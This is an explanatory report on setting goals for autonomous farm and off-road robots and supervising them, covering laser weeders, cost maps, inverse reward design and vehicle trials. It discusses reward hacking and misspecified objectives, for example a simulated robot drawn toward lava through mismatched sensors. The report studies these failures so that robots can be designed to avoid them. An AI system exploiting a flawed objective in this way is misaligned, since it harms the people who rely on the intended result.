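# Specifying goals for and overseeing autonomous robots in farms and other outdoor terrain

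## Outdoor robots and the people who oversee them

An outdoor robot senses its surroundings and moves or works in them without a person constantly steering it. On farms, these robots pull cultivators, plant seed, hoe or spray weeds, and pick fruit. Researchers also drive robotic vehicles through forest, grass and gravel to study how a computer can judge unpaved, unmarked ground. Many of the machines are heavy, some carry blades, chemicals or lasers, and they often work with no one nearby. People still have to tell them what to do and notice when they do it badly.

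### The machines

Driverless tractors are the largest outdoor robots, and many are ordinary tractors with an added kit. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes a kit from the manufacturer Agco for tillage, the work of loosening soil before planting. The farmer supplies a map, and the software plans and carries out a simple field task. A Kentucky farmer plants 2,000 acres of row crops with a retrofitted tractor, according to *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026).

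Weeding robots are usually smaller and get most of the research attention. In *Innovations in Robots for Weed and Pest Control*, Furnitto, Todde and colleagues (2026) reviewed 83 studies and counted 30 on weeding, 17 on detecting weeds, 15 on spraying and 15 on machines that both weed and spray. They also criticize the literature for often blurring prototypes with machines close to sale, so these counts reflect laboratory work more than use on farms.

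A mechanical weeder cuts weeds, pulls them up, buries them or breaks the contact between root and soil. Weeding between rows is fairly tolerant of error, but weeding within a row, among the crop plants, requires accuracy of a centimetre or better. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* that small errors of position or timing within the row leave weeds standing or injure the crop. A spot sprayer has an easier job in one respect, because it opens a nozzle as the nozzle passes over a weed and never has to touch the plant.

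Machines harvest grain and root vegetables well because a whole field is ready at once. Tomatoes ripen a few at a time, so a robot has to find the ripe ones and pick them without disturbing the rest, as UK-RAS Network's *Agricultural Robotics* (2018) explains. Some small robots carry sensors between rows of corn. They rely on *row following*, which means driving between or along crop rows by sensing the plants.

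### One weeding robot, from image to laser

A team at the University of Georgia built a laser weeder for cotton and described it in *Autonomous diode laser weeding mobile robot in cotton field using deep learning* (2024). The weeder is an electric rover 123 centimetres long, with a laser on a movable arm at the front.

People made most of the important choices before the robot moved. They trained its detection network to find one weed, Palmer amaranth, and recorded the satellite-positioning coordinates of the route. They also set the laser dose at 10 joules (5 watts for two seconds), which had reliably killed young weeds in the team's earlier tests.

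The robot then runs a loop. A camera photographs the ground, and if no image arrives, the program exits. If the network finds no weed in the image, the rover drives on and tries again. If it finds one, the stereo camera, whose two lenses let the computer work out depth, supplies the weed's position in three dimensions. The computer uses that position to calculate how far the rover should drive and how far the arm should move sideways. The arm stops about 6 centimetres from the stem and the laser fires, while small motors swing the beam back and forth to make up for imperfect aim. The arm then withdraws to avoid hitting the cotton, and the loop starts again.

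The robot steers at the same time, using a second camera and a second network to detect the path between the rows. The route planner treats the edges of that path as obstacles. In field tests, the robot strayed from its intended line by an average of 12.1 centimetres.

People can also disable the laser by pressing an emergency button on the robot, but only if they are within reach of it. Staff nearby wore laser safety glasses.

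In the first field experiment, the laser missed about a third of the weeds it aimed at. It also aimed at some of the wrong plants, mostly look-alikes growing in the row. A single pass killed 47% of the weeds. The team retrained the detector with images from that experiment, tilted the laser downward and later added software to track each weed as the rover moved, and the single-pass kill rate rose to 72%. With tracking, the beam hit 93% of its targets indoors and 83.7% in the cotton field.

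Someone walking beside the robot could have seen many of these errors as they happened, such as a wheel on a cotton plant or a beam hitting bare soil. Weeds that survive a direct hit are harder to spot. The robot doesn't go back to check for them, and the team watched the plots for a week to find them. Surviving weeds compete with the crop for the rest of the season, so the loss may only become visible at harvest, months after anyone could have corrected the machine. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots whose AI models turn images and instructions into movement, warns that a robot that confuses crops with weeds may also put herbicide in the wrong place, and that the damage can build up before anyone sees it.

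### Objectives and cost maps

An *objective* is what a robot's software is meant to achieve, and designers may write it as a reward to maximise or a penalty to minimise. The cotton farmer wants a good crop at harvest, but the Georgia robot has the narrower task of hitting the stems of Palmer amaranth with a laser beam. This task is a *proxy objective*, which is the objective the designer wrote down rather than what the designer wants.

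The robot's detector and performance measures don't cover everything that can harm the cotton. The detector ignores other weed species, which also take water from the crop. The team's performance measures include correct and false detections, hits, misses and dead weeds, but not damaged cotton. The designers clearly cared about the cotton, because they made the arm withdraw before the rover moves, but they made this a separate rule rather than part of the score.

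*Design of a six wheel suspension and a three-axis linear actuation mechanism* (2025) describes a laser weeder that was tested for the best driving speed together with the rate of weed detection. If the robot had been scored only on hectares per hour, it would have done best by driving past weeds too fast for its camera to detect them.

The objective for driving is often a *cost map*, which assigns each patch of ground ahead a number for how undesirable it is to drive over. *DGT-Map* (2026) writes this as a function c(x, y, θ, v) with values between 0 and 1, where x and y are the position, θ is the direction of travel and v is the vehicle. Higher values mean harder or less desirable ground. Direction matters because a furrow that is easy to drive along can be rough to drive across.

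In *FLINT*, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) show how to make such a map using a single camera on a small wheeled research vehicle. A neural network divides each image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and estimates the probability that the robot can cross each one. Software projects those estimates onto an overhead map of the ground, and a route planner looks for an easy way through.

The costs assigned to terrain reflect judgement as well as measurement. Bonilla and colleagues point out that a robot that can crush brush will label it passable, and the label stays the same when someone copies it to a smaller robot that can't. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) adds that the label also depends on the preference of the person in charge, and concludes that no single correct label exists. On a farm, bare soil between rows might get a low cost, a wet patch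 a higher one and a crop plant the highest, but a photograph of the field doesn't show how many metres of mud the robot should cross to avoid damaging one lettuce.

### What a field lacks

A factory can fence off a robot while it works, but fields have no such safety infrastructure, which UK-RAS Network considers a basic difference between the two settings. The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026) lets makers of autonomous mobile machinery protect people either by having the machine work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or by equipping it with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. It requires both where the risk assessment calls for them. A farmer who cannot enclose forty hectares therefore depends on the sensors, but a tall crop can hide a person from them.

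The plants also change from week to week. A robot that has learned to follow rows of young corn sees a different scene once leaves hang across the gap between rows. In *LeCropFollow* (2026), a study of a small robot in late-season corn, every method did noticeably worse than in its original published tests, which typically took place in flatter and more uniform fields. This is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained on and those it meets in use. It can also happen within a day. Glare impaired the Georgia detector from about an hour after the sun's highest point until about three hours before sunset, so the team ran its experiments in the morning.

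That choice amounts to an informal *operational design domain*, the written set of conditions in which a machine is designed to work safely. For the cotton robot, a first draft might specify mornings, young Palmer amaranth, and rows at least 90 centimetres apart. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) argues that farm machines need a fuller description than road vehicles because they drive and work at the same time, and each activity has its own limits. For example, wet or stony soil can ruin a mechanical hoe's work even where the robot can drive easily.

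Serious hazards are hard to test for because they are rare. If a person stepped into a machine's path at random, on average once in every 1,000 working hours, about nine in ten 100-hour trials would include no such encounter. A clean record from a short trial is therefore weak evidence that the machine would stop for a person.

Communication is also patchy. Only 17% of farmers in a National Farmers' Union survey had reliable mobile coverage across all the outdoor areas of their farms, according to FarmingUK's *Just 17% of farmers report reliable mobile signal across their farms* (2026). Results take longer to arrive than in a factory, where an engineer can inspect a finished part within minutes and adjust the robot the same day. Someone who tunes a weeder for yield may get only one harvest a year to learn from.

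### Forms of supervision

An *operator* is a person at the machine's controls, on board or within reach. A *supervisor* is responsible for one or more machines without being at their controls. One person can switch between these roles. For example, a farmer can drive a hybrid tractor to the field and then switch it to autonomous work. The technology firm Hexagon expects such tractors to come before fully driverless farms, according to FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026).

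Under the closest supervision, an operator can take over from the robot at any moment, as in the *FLINT* trials. Bonilla and colleagues counted every takeover in these trials and used recordings to classify each one by hand as minor or major. A takeover was minor if the robot had judged the ground correctly but its planner could not manage a sharp turn or a fork in the trail. It was major if the cost map had marked dangerous ground as safe, or safe ground as dangerous, and the operator had to steer the robot away from the resulting hazard.

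An *intervention*, in the broad sense, is any time a person takes over, stops, resets or rescues a robot. In *LeCropFollow*, for example, someone put the corn robot back in the middle of the row after each collision. The number of interventions depends on the definition used, so a study that counts only takeovers will report fewer than one that also counts resets, even if the two robots behave identically.

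Other arrangements divide the work between a person and the machine. Gao and colleagues describe weeders in which a person corrects the machine's recognition of plants while the machine moves the blades quickly and repetitively. In *A Variable Autonomy approach for an Automated Weeding Platform* (2023), the farmer uses a planning program to set, edit, remove or stop the robot's tasks. Rance-Unger (2026), in *Automation reaches new heights on farm*, shows an uncrewed tractor and grain cart that a person operates remotely and calls to the combine harvester when the combine's hopper needs emptying.

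At the far end is a supervisor who does other work and gets a message only when the machine stops. This arrangement would allow one person to oversee many machines, and researchers call an estimate of how many the *fan-out*. Its weakness is that the machine reports only the problems it detects. When the Georgia robot mistook another plant for Palmer amaranth, it aimed at the plant instead of stopping.

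A machine with no driver may still have a supervisor, and an empty cab doesn't rule out either. Under the EU regulation, a driver may ride on the machine, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. An autonomous machine must ensure its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement, but it may still have a supervisor. The regulation describes the supervisor's role as remote and "non permanent" surveillance through a device that delivers information and alerts and accepts limited orders. The supervisor may start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. If a machine needs this supervisory function, it must not be able to operate while the function is inactive.

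That last rule is hard to reconcile with patchy rural phone coverage. Hexagon's report calls for machines that keep working safely when the connection drops, whereas a strict reading of the regulation would require some of them to stop. A local radio link might satisfy both, but the supervisor would have to stay within range. California's long dispute over whether a farm machine needs a person at its controls depends on the related question of what a person on the spot adds that sensors and a remote supervisor do not.

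### Three problems and the evidence on them

Goals can leave out something that matters, such as when a weeding robot is judged by how many weeds it kills but not by how much cotton it damages. Systems can also fail when the season or the site changes. People near a machine may have little protection beyond its sensors and a remote supervisor.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory can show how a stated goal may fail under given assumptions, but not how often that happens on farms. Vehicle trials test whether a driving objective produces good driving on the ground where the trial took place. Image benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled photographs, measure how much weed detection changes between fields and years. Trials in crop rows show how often a person has to step in as the plants grow. Written standards set out what a machine must do and where, but do not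 show whether it complies. Sensor tests and risk models can estimate the chance that a machine fails to detect a person in time, if their assumptions about people's behaviour hold. Supervision studies can show how many robots are too many for one person to watch. Records of working machines are the only evidence from whole seasons of ordinary use, but they can yield an accident rate only if someone has counted the operating hours as well as the accidents.

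## Theory: why a stated goal can fail in terrain its designer did not foresee

When a designer leaves standing water out of a cost map, it is usually because she wrote and tested the map for dry ground and never had to consider water, not because she decided it was harmless. But the route planner needs a number for every patch of ground, so leaving out the penalty for water has the same effect as setting it to zero.

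Better optimisation doesn't fix this and can make it worse. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete statement of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. These losses arise because everything the person values draws on shared resources. A system that pushes hard on the items in its objective takes time, space or money from the items left out, such as the undamaged cotton that a count of dead weeds ignores. The result doesn't establish how often such losses occur on farms.

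### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths and designs the robot's objective for both, but the robot later encounters lava. Alice's tests contained no lava, so adding a heavy lava penalty to her objective would not have changed the robot's behaviour in them. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she wanted the robot to ignore lava. Her weights on grass and dirt are much better evidence of what she wanted, because changing them could have changed the route she saw the robot take.

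Inverse reward design starts from the objective the designer wrote and calculates which objectives she might have meant.

A route ξ has *features* φ(ξ), a list of quantities such as metres of grass and metres of dirt. An objective is a list of weights, one for each feature, and a route's reward is the weighted sum of its features. (A cost is a negative reward.) The proxy's weights are v, a candidate for the true weights is w, and the training environment is M. Given proxy v, the robot picks route ξ in M with probability proportional to exp(v·φ(ξ)), so it mostly takes high-scoring routes. Averaging the features over the routes it picks gives f(v), a summary of what the robot does in training under proxy v.

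Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then assume that a designer is likelier to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in training, as judged by the true objective. That gives the likelihood of the proxy:

P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·f(v)) / Z(w)

The left side is the probability that a designer who really wants w would write v for environment M. The number β expresses how good she is at her job. At β = 0 she picks proxies blindly and her choice carries no information, while a large β means she almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) is the normalising term, which makes the probabilities of all the proxies she could have written add up to one:

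Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·f(u)) du

Here u runs over every available proxy. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate objective once the robot has the proxy:

P(w | v, M) ∝ [exp(β w·f(v)) / Z(w)] × P(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone wrote a proxy, and ∝ means "proportional to".

Z(w) affects how probable each candidate for the designer's true goal becomes. Suppose she could have written only two cost maps, one that keeps the robot on the headland (the strip at the edge of the field) and one that sends it across the crop, and she wrote the headland map. Let β = 1, and consider two candidates for what she wants. If a candidate scores both routes at 3, she has no reason to prefer either map, so the likelihood of her choice is one half. If a candidate scores the headland at 3 and the crop at 0, the likelihood is e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95.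 If the two candidates started out equally probable, the one that protects the crop now has a probability of about 66%. Without Z(w), they would remain equally probable, because both give the headland route the same score.

If the training ground has no water, every proxy leads to routes with zero metres of it, so the water weight in w multiplies zero in the numerator and everywhere inside Z(w), and drops out of the formula. As long as the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the water weight equals its prior.

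Computing Z(w) exactly is usually infeasible, because it requires solving a separate route-planning problem for each proxy in the integral. The team tried two approximations, one that sums over a limited sample of proxies and another that integrates over routes instead of proxies. The second amounts to pretending that Alice had demonstrated the proxy's behaviour β times and then inferring her goal from the demonstrations.

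### The Lavaland experiments

The team tested the method on a simulated grid called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot took its proxy literally. Another used inverse reward design to draw a sample of objectives from the posterior, then planned for the worst of them. The team measured the fraction of runs in which each robot entered a lava square.

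In the two simpler versions, the robot had ready-made indicators of terrain type. The side-effect version only added lava to the test map. The other version tested for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the objective. It gave the robot two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but at test time lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A literal robot might head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. The cautious robot went to the real target, which both sensors identified as the target.

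Inverse reward design reduced entries into lava in both versions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the results in a bar chart and give no percentages in the text, but they describe the method as reliable in these simple cases.

The two harder versions removed the lava indicator. Each square instead produced 50 numbers, drawn at random around an average for its terrain type. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the team fitted a proxy directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 sampled examples of the three known terrains, the results followed the same pattern as before. When they first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. A classifier with three labels must assign lava one of them, and if that label is "target", the robot has a reason to drive there.

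That last version is the closest to a farm robot's situation. The Georgia cotton weeder's detector made the same kind of mistake when it labelled look-alike plants as Palmer amaranth.

The Lavaland experiments involved no human designers. A program drew the proxy at random in the simple versions, and the team set the rewards in the harder ones. The experiments therefore test whether the inference works if designers behave as the formula assumes, but not whether real designers behave that way.

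### A route through standing water

Suppose a field robot has to get past a flooded stretch. The route through the water is 20 metres and the dry detour is 45 metres, at one unit of cost per metre. No training field had standing water, so the posterior says nothing new about its extra cost. The prior allows three values, 0, 5 and 50, with equal probability. (The numbers are invented.)

| How the robot plans | Cost of crossing | Cost of detour | Choice |
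|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the proxy literally | 20 | 45 | Crosses |
| Averages over the possibilities | 38.3 | 45 | Crosses |
| Plans for the worst case | 70 | 45 | Takes the detour |

The averaging robot adds the mean extra cost, 55/3 or about 18.3, to the 20 metres, so it behaves just like a robot that is certain the extra cost of water is 18.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected averaging because it discards the uncertainty that their method computes.

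The worst-case robot's choice isn't obviously right, though. If the water is harmless, the detour wastes 25 units, and if the extra cost is 5, it wastes 20. If the extra cost is 50, the detour saves 25. Over many such puddles, the worst-case robot uses about 6.7 units more per puddle than the averaging one. That isn't worthwhile if 50 represents some lost time and a muddy wheel. If it represents a drowned machine, 50 was too low, and with any figure above 70 the averaging robot would take the detour as well, so worst-case planning is partly a substitute for assigning a realistic cost to disaster.

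The method also depends on someone having imagined the disaster. If the largest extra penalty in the prior had been 20, the worst-case penalty for crossing would be 40, and the cautious robot would drive in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't expect their method to perform well unless the prior gives some weight to a good approximation of the true objective.

Sampling causes a related problem, because the robot only checks the objectives it draws. If an objective that penalizes deep water had a probability of one in 1,000, a sample of 100 objectives would miss it about nine times in ten. The team encountered a version of this problem when they compared two ways of taking the worst case. A robot can look for the single objective that gives the whole route the worst score, or it can look for the worst objective at each step. Suppose one sampled objective puts a penalty of 50 on water and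 none on mud, and another does the reverse. A route through both then has a worst-case penalty of 50 under the whole-route rule and 100 under the step-by-step rule. The step-by-step rule is more pessimistic, and it was also substantially more robust in their trials. They suspect this is because a sampled objective then only has to be right about one kind of terrain, rather than all of them at once.

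### Designers who were wrong from the start

Everything above assumes that the proxy worked in training. The formula allows for a careless designer, through β, but not for one who makes the same mistake every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such systematic bias as future work, and there is reason to worry about it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study the related problem of inferring what people want from what they do, and point out that the real link between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models. The exponential formula for the designer belongs to the same family as those models.

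Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object more basically that a single true objective may not exist. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the person in charge has them the wrong way round, so any reward that looks right to her sends the robot to the unsafe state. Better inference about her reward can't help, because she holds constant the outcome she expects rather than a reward. They propose that the robot should infer the outcomes she expects and ask about any it is unsure of.

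They compared this with a version of inverse reward design on five kinds of small grid. In one, the person was wrong about where certain types of terrain lay, much like a farmer who hasn't walked the bottom of the field since it rained. The robot using inverse reward design violated expectations in almost every setting, with an average of 0.9 to 6 violations per task. Their own method violated none, but needed to ask an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions.

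I put more weight on the switches than on this comparison. To save computation, Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the posterior and assigned fixed rewards and penalties to states, so their version of inverse reward design had none of the uncertainty that makes the original cautious. Their own method was also given the person's mistaken beliefs and a correct answer to every question.

Inverse reward design also needs to know M, the environment for which the designer wrote the proxy. The model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) does not use M. It treats the proxy as independent of the environment once the true reward is given, so the proxy adds no information about where the agent is working. A farm robot might accidentally be left without M if its maker kept no record of the fields, seasons and soils for which the weights were chosen. The software then cannot distinguish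 a weight that someone tested from one that nobody ever needed.

### When every growth stage looks new

Caution hinders the robot little in Lavaland, because lava covers 5% of the map and there is usually a way round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. In a field, the crop itself may look unfamiliar once late-season corn has closed over the rows, and a robot this cautious would avoid it.

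If the detour in the puddle example now runs through tall corn the robot has never seen, with the same three possible extra costs, the detour's worst case rises from 45 to 95. The worst case for crossing the water is still 70, so the cautious robot drives into the water. When every route is equally unfamiliar, worst-case planning again picks the shortest one.

The robot may also be free to stay where it is. Whether it does depends on the planner's reference point, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss in an appendix. A worst-case planner needs a reference point because rewards are only meaningful by comparison. If the reference is the robot's starting state, the robot tends to stay put when its uncertainty is very high. If the reference is average behaviour in training, the robot tries to do whatever most resembles training. The training reference worked best in their trials, which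 they attribute to the test maps being so similar to the training maps. They expect the right choice to vary from case to case. A late-season field is a poor match for a spring one, so the evidence for the training reference is weakest when the season has changed, which is when a farmer would most need it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a rule for when such a robot should stop. The software works out what its default program would do, then measures the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded state with the same action. If the distance is below a threshold, the robot carries on, and otherwise it asks for help. A lower threshold makes the robot safer, but it asks for help more often.

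If this rule were applied to corn, with height as the only feature and a threshold of 5 centimetres, a crop growing 2 centimetres a day would make the robot ask every third day, or about 33 times in a 100-day season. Many farmers could accept that, so growth by itself need not cause constant stopping. Adding leaf cover, soil moisture and light, each with ten distinguishable levels, gives 33,000 combinations. The robot would meet only some of them, but it could meet several in a single row. The danger of constant stopping comes from measuring novelty on features that change from plant to plant or hour to hour, and from failing to apply one answer to the rest of the field.

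### Asking a person

If a person can look at the puddle and report its true cost, the robot can cross when the extra cost is 0 or 5 and go round when it is 50, which lowers the average cost to 30. The report is therefore worth 8.3 units to the averaging robot and 15 to the worst-case one, before subtracting anything for the interruption to the person. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation makes the general point that a system has an incentive to seek supervision if it is uncertain about its goal, but not if it treats its objective as final.

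The software can ask the designer some questions before the robot is deployed. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), it asks the designer to make a series of small choices between objectives. In one example, Alice is buying flights. Her proxy objective penalises price and stopovers and picks the right flight in training, but she forgot to include her dislike of overnight flights. Knowing her favourite flight doesn't reveal this. The software therefore offers her two objectives that would each pick a flight she likes less, a $6 overnight one and an $8 daytime one, and can infer the missing preference when she chooses the more expensive flight. In simulations with artificial designers, as few as five small questions like this led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023)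 extends the approach but, because of performance problems, keeps only the questions that ask for a choice from a set and drops those that ask the designer to set individual weights.

Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer a weight for a feature that is absent from the training environment. In the example of the farmer and the puddle, someone would have to include water in that environment before the method could infer a weight for it.

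In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), software searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one where the designer's response would most reduce its uncertainty about the intended objective. The designer then writes an objective that works there. He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car merging into another lane, first with artificial designers and then with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts' objectives led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when the software chose scenes this way than when it proposed random scenes or the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor guide to where an objective would fail. In one revealing scene, the current objective caused a crash on a fairly empty road with two other cars.

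He and Dragan say that their method works best when the collection of simulated environments includes everything the robot will meet. If the simulator has no puddles, the method will never propose an environment with one. The method is still progress, because adding water to a list of things to simulate is much easier than deciding in advance how many metres of detour are worth taking to avoid it.

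In other work, the robot asks for guidance while it is running. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives novelty a negative value and lets a human or other mentor take over, with a frequency that shrinks towards zero over time. It also acknowledges that no agent can guarantee safety by itself in fully general environments. However, takeovers may still be frequent in the first season, when a farmer decides whether to keep the machine.

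A robot in a field with patchy phone coverage may be unable to ask a person for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no one to ask. It can act or abstain, and it learns only where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. The guarantees depend on how often the agent meets very unfamiliar inputs. They also depend on the assumption that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes. A plank across a ditch and a shadow of the same shape would strain that assumption, because they can look alike but only the plank could hold the robot. Abstaining also has a downside on a farm, since weeds keep growing while the robot waits.

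### Narrowing the uncertainty with data

A robot can sometimes learn about new ground by driving on it. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024) describes a robot whose operator has ranked three known terrains. When the robot reaches a pebble pavement that looks unfamiliar, it compares the readings from its motion and joint sensors with those from the known terrains. The readings are closest to those from concrete, so the robot gives the pebbles the same rank as concrete and updates its visual model to match. Cost maps learned from driving try to do more broadly what this robot does by direct comparison.

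In the puddle example, data like this could replace the three guesses of 0, 5 and 50 with a much narrower range. The robot has to touch the ground first, which is fine for pebbles but risky for water of unknown depth. To limit that risk, a supervisor could drive the robot through a shallow edge, or the maker could test it in a flooded yard. Feel also measures only how the ground affects the robot. A young lettuce under a wheel may feel much like a weed, so a smooth ride would not show whether the robot had damaged the crop.

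## Vehicle trials of written and learned driving objectives

Engineers can give an outdoor vehicle its driving objective by writing a reward by hand, having the vehicle learn costs from the roughness it senses in the ground, or inferring costs from how a skilled person drives. Research teams have tried all three on real vehicles. Most of them judge the result by how often a person had to take over, which limits what the trials can show.

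### A written reward for a crop-row robot

The corn robot in *LeCropFollow* learned to drive in a simulator before it went into a field. At each step, the software calculated a reward r:

r = exp(−10(v − v₀)²) / (1 + exp(p))

p = 1.2ω² + 0.6(|Δv| + |Δω|) + 30c

Here v is the forward speed, v₀ is the target speed and ω is the turning rate in radians per second. Δv and Δω are the changes in speed and turning rate since the previous step, and c is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The numerator shrinks as the robot departs from its target speed, and the denominator grows when the robot turns, changes speed or turning rate abruptly, or hits something.

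The field trials used a target of 0.9 m/s. With that target and a steady speed and turning rate, the formula gives these values:

| Driving | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Straight ahead at 0.9 m/s | 0.5 |
| At 0.9 m/s while turning at 0.9 rad/s | 0.27 |
| Straight ahead at 0.5 m/s | 0.10 |
| Straight ahead at 0.1 m/s | 0.0008 |
| Colliding at 0.9 m/s | about 0.0000000000001 |

A collision reduces the reward for one step to zero but never makes it negative. The stronger deterrent is that a collision ends the training run, so the robot loses all later reward. The software gives each step 99% of the weight of the one before, so driving on target indefinitely yields a total of 0.5/0.01, or 50, while crawling indefinitely at 0.1 m/s yields about 0.08. (Training runs stopped after 500 steps at most, which barely changes these totals.) A single on-target step yields 0.5, so a robot that drives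 at full speed for one step and then crashes scores higher than one that crawls safely indefinitely.

Under the formula, slowing down briefly can be worthwhile, but waiting is not. Crawling for ten steps early in a run gives up about 4.8, which is justified if it removes a collision risk of more than about one in ten.

The robot couldn't wait or reverse anyway, because the software converts every command into a forward speed between 0.1 and 1.0 m/s. The reward also has no term for asking a person what to do. *AnyTraverse* (2025) describes software that does call an operator when it has low confidence in the ground ahead or when the scene looks unfamiliar. In tests on recorded off-road images, new calls levelled off in most environments after the first exposure.

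The reward also has no term for damage to plants, such as a torn leaf or a wheel on the roots, unless it counts as a collision. The simulator represents the plants as plain coloured cylinders. The speed term ignores position, so a robot that slips through a gap and drives down the neighbouring row at 0.9 m/s still receives 0.5 per step.

*Optimizing Navigation And Chemical Application in Precision Agriculture With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases the reward for a scouting and spraying robot on the attainable yield of each unit of field and the price per bushel, and scores spraying a healthy plot separately from failing to spray an infected one. An advantage of this reward is that a farmer could dispute its numbers much more easily than a coefficient of 1.2 on the square of the turning rate.

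### Written rewards on full-size vehicles

Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026), in *MILER*, trained a driving program in a simple simulator and put it on two vehicles weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes. The reward increases with progress along a route and decreases with abrupt driving, collisions, and going too fast near obstacles or on grass. The speed limit on grass falls to 1.5 m/s when there is no firm ground under the vehicle, and on the test track the vehicle slowed down through tall grass.

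The team started with weaker versions of these penalties and raised them over the first 2% of training, because full-strength penalties from the start might have taught the program that the safest policy is to stay still. *Trajectory First* (2025) deliberately produced the same kind of failure in a simulated button-pressing task. With a much larger collision penalty, a standard training method produced robots that never touched the button. A designer worried about crop damage therefore can't choose an enormous penalty and assume that the robot will still do its work.

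Each of the two vehicles was meant to drive three laps of a 3-kilometre track, and together they covered 17.3 kilometres without human intervention. The second vehicle stopped during its last lap, in rain and fading light, at a narrow gap it had driven through one lap earlier. The reward was the same on both laps, but the vehicle's map of obstacles had changed and now showed the gap as too narrow.

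Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TADPO*, trained a 2-ton off-road vehicle with a similar reward for progress and penalties for collisions, damage and jerky motion. It completed an 800-metre course at an average of 3.41 m/s. On a 120-metre stretch with randomly placed traffic barrels, it got 71% of the way on average over 12 runs.

Changing the training terrain can change a robot's behaviour as much as changing the reward. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) kept the reward weights fixed and edited the simulated terrain. Placing a beam in a gap, for example, made the robot jump instead of rolling through. Inverse reward design also relies on the link between an objective and the environment it was written for. Most of the bicycle's outdoor failures came from things it could not perceive, such as thin obstacles, and from vegetation that its sensors registered as solid,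 so a better reward would not have fixed them.

### Costs learned from how the ride feels

In 2022, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University had a vehicle work out its own costs from its motion sensor. Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues (2022), in *How Does It Feel?*, started from about five hours of recordings from an all-terrain vehicle (ATV). For each moment, their software takes the last second of vertical acceleration and splits it by frequency. It then adds up the power between 1 and 30 cycles per second:

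ĉ = ∫ S(f) df, from f = 1 to f = 30

S(f) is the power at frequency f, and ĉ is the cost of the ground the vehicle has just crossed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The software cuts the matching two-metre-square patch from an overhead map of colour and height. A neural network then learns to predict ĉ from the patch and the vehicle's speed. During a drive, the network predicts a cost for every patch in view, and the planner looks for a route with a low total cost that ends near the goal.

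Three people scored 220 five-second drives from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The team chose the 1–30 frequency band for the sensor-based cost because it matched the raters' average scores best, with a correlation of 0.66. The cost therefore accounts for about 44% of the variation in those averages.

A network trained this way learns only about ground the ATV has driven over, and drivers collecting data avoid hitting obstacles such as trees. For these most dangerous cases, the team therefore added a hand-written rule, a second map that marks anything above a set height as impassable.

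The baseline used the height map alone. On two controlled courses, the straight line to the goal crossed rough ground or vegetation, and a smoother dirt path led around it. On the first course, which was 400 metres long, the vehicle drove straight over the grass in all five baseline runs but took the dirt paths with the learned map. In one of the five learned-map runs, it took the left-hand path, which eventually forced it back into the vegetation, and the driver stopped the run to prevent damage. The vehicle strayed from the straight line by an average of 3.39 metres with the learned map and 1.29 metres with the baseline. On the second course, which was 200 metres long, the vehicle made three runs with each map, and the driver stopped one of the baseline runs. The average distances from the straight line were close, at 2.68 metres with the learned map and 2.44 metres with the baseline, but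 the learned map's routes were much more consistent.

The team also counted interventions on three longer courses:

| Course | Length | Baseline | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: forest trail with tight turns | 400 m | 7 | 3 |
| Blue: hills, gravel, some vegetation 1 m tall | 3,150 m | 9 | 6 |
| Green: about half in tall vegetation | 950 m | 11 | 7 |

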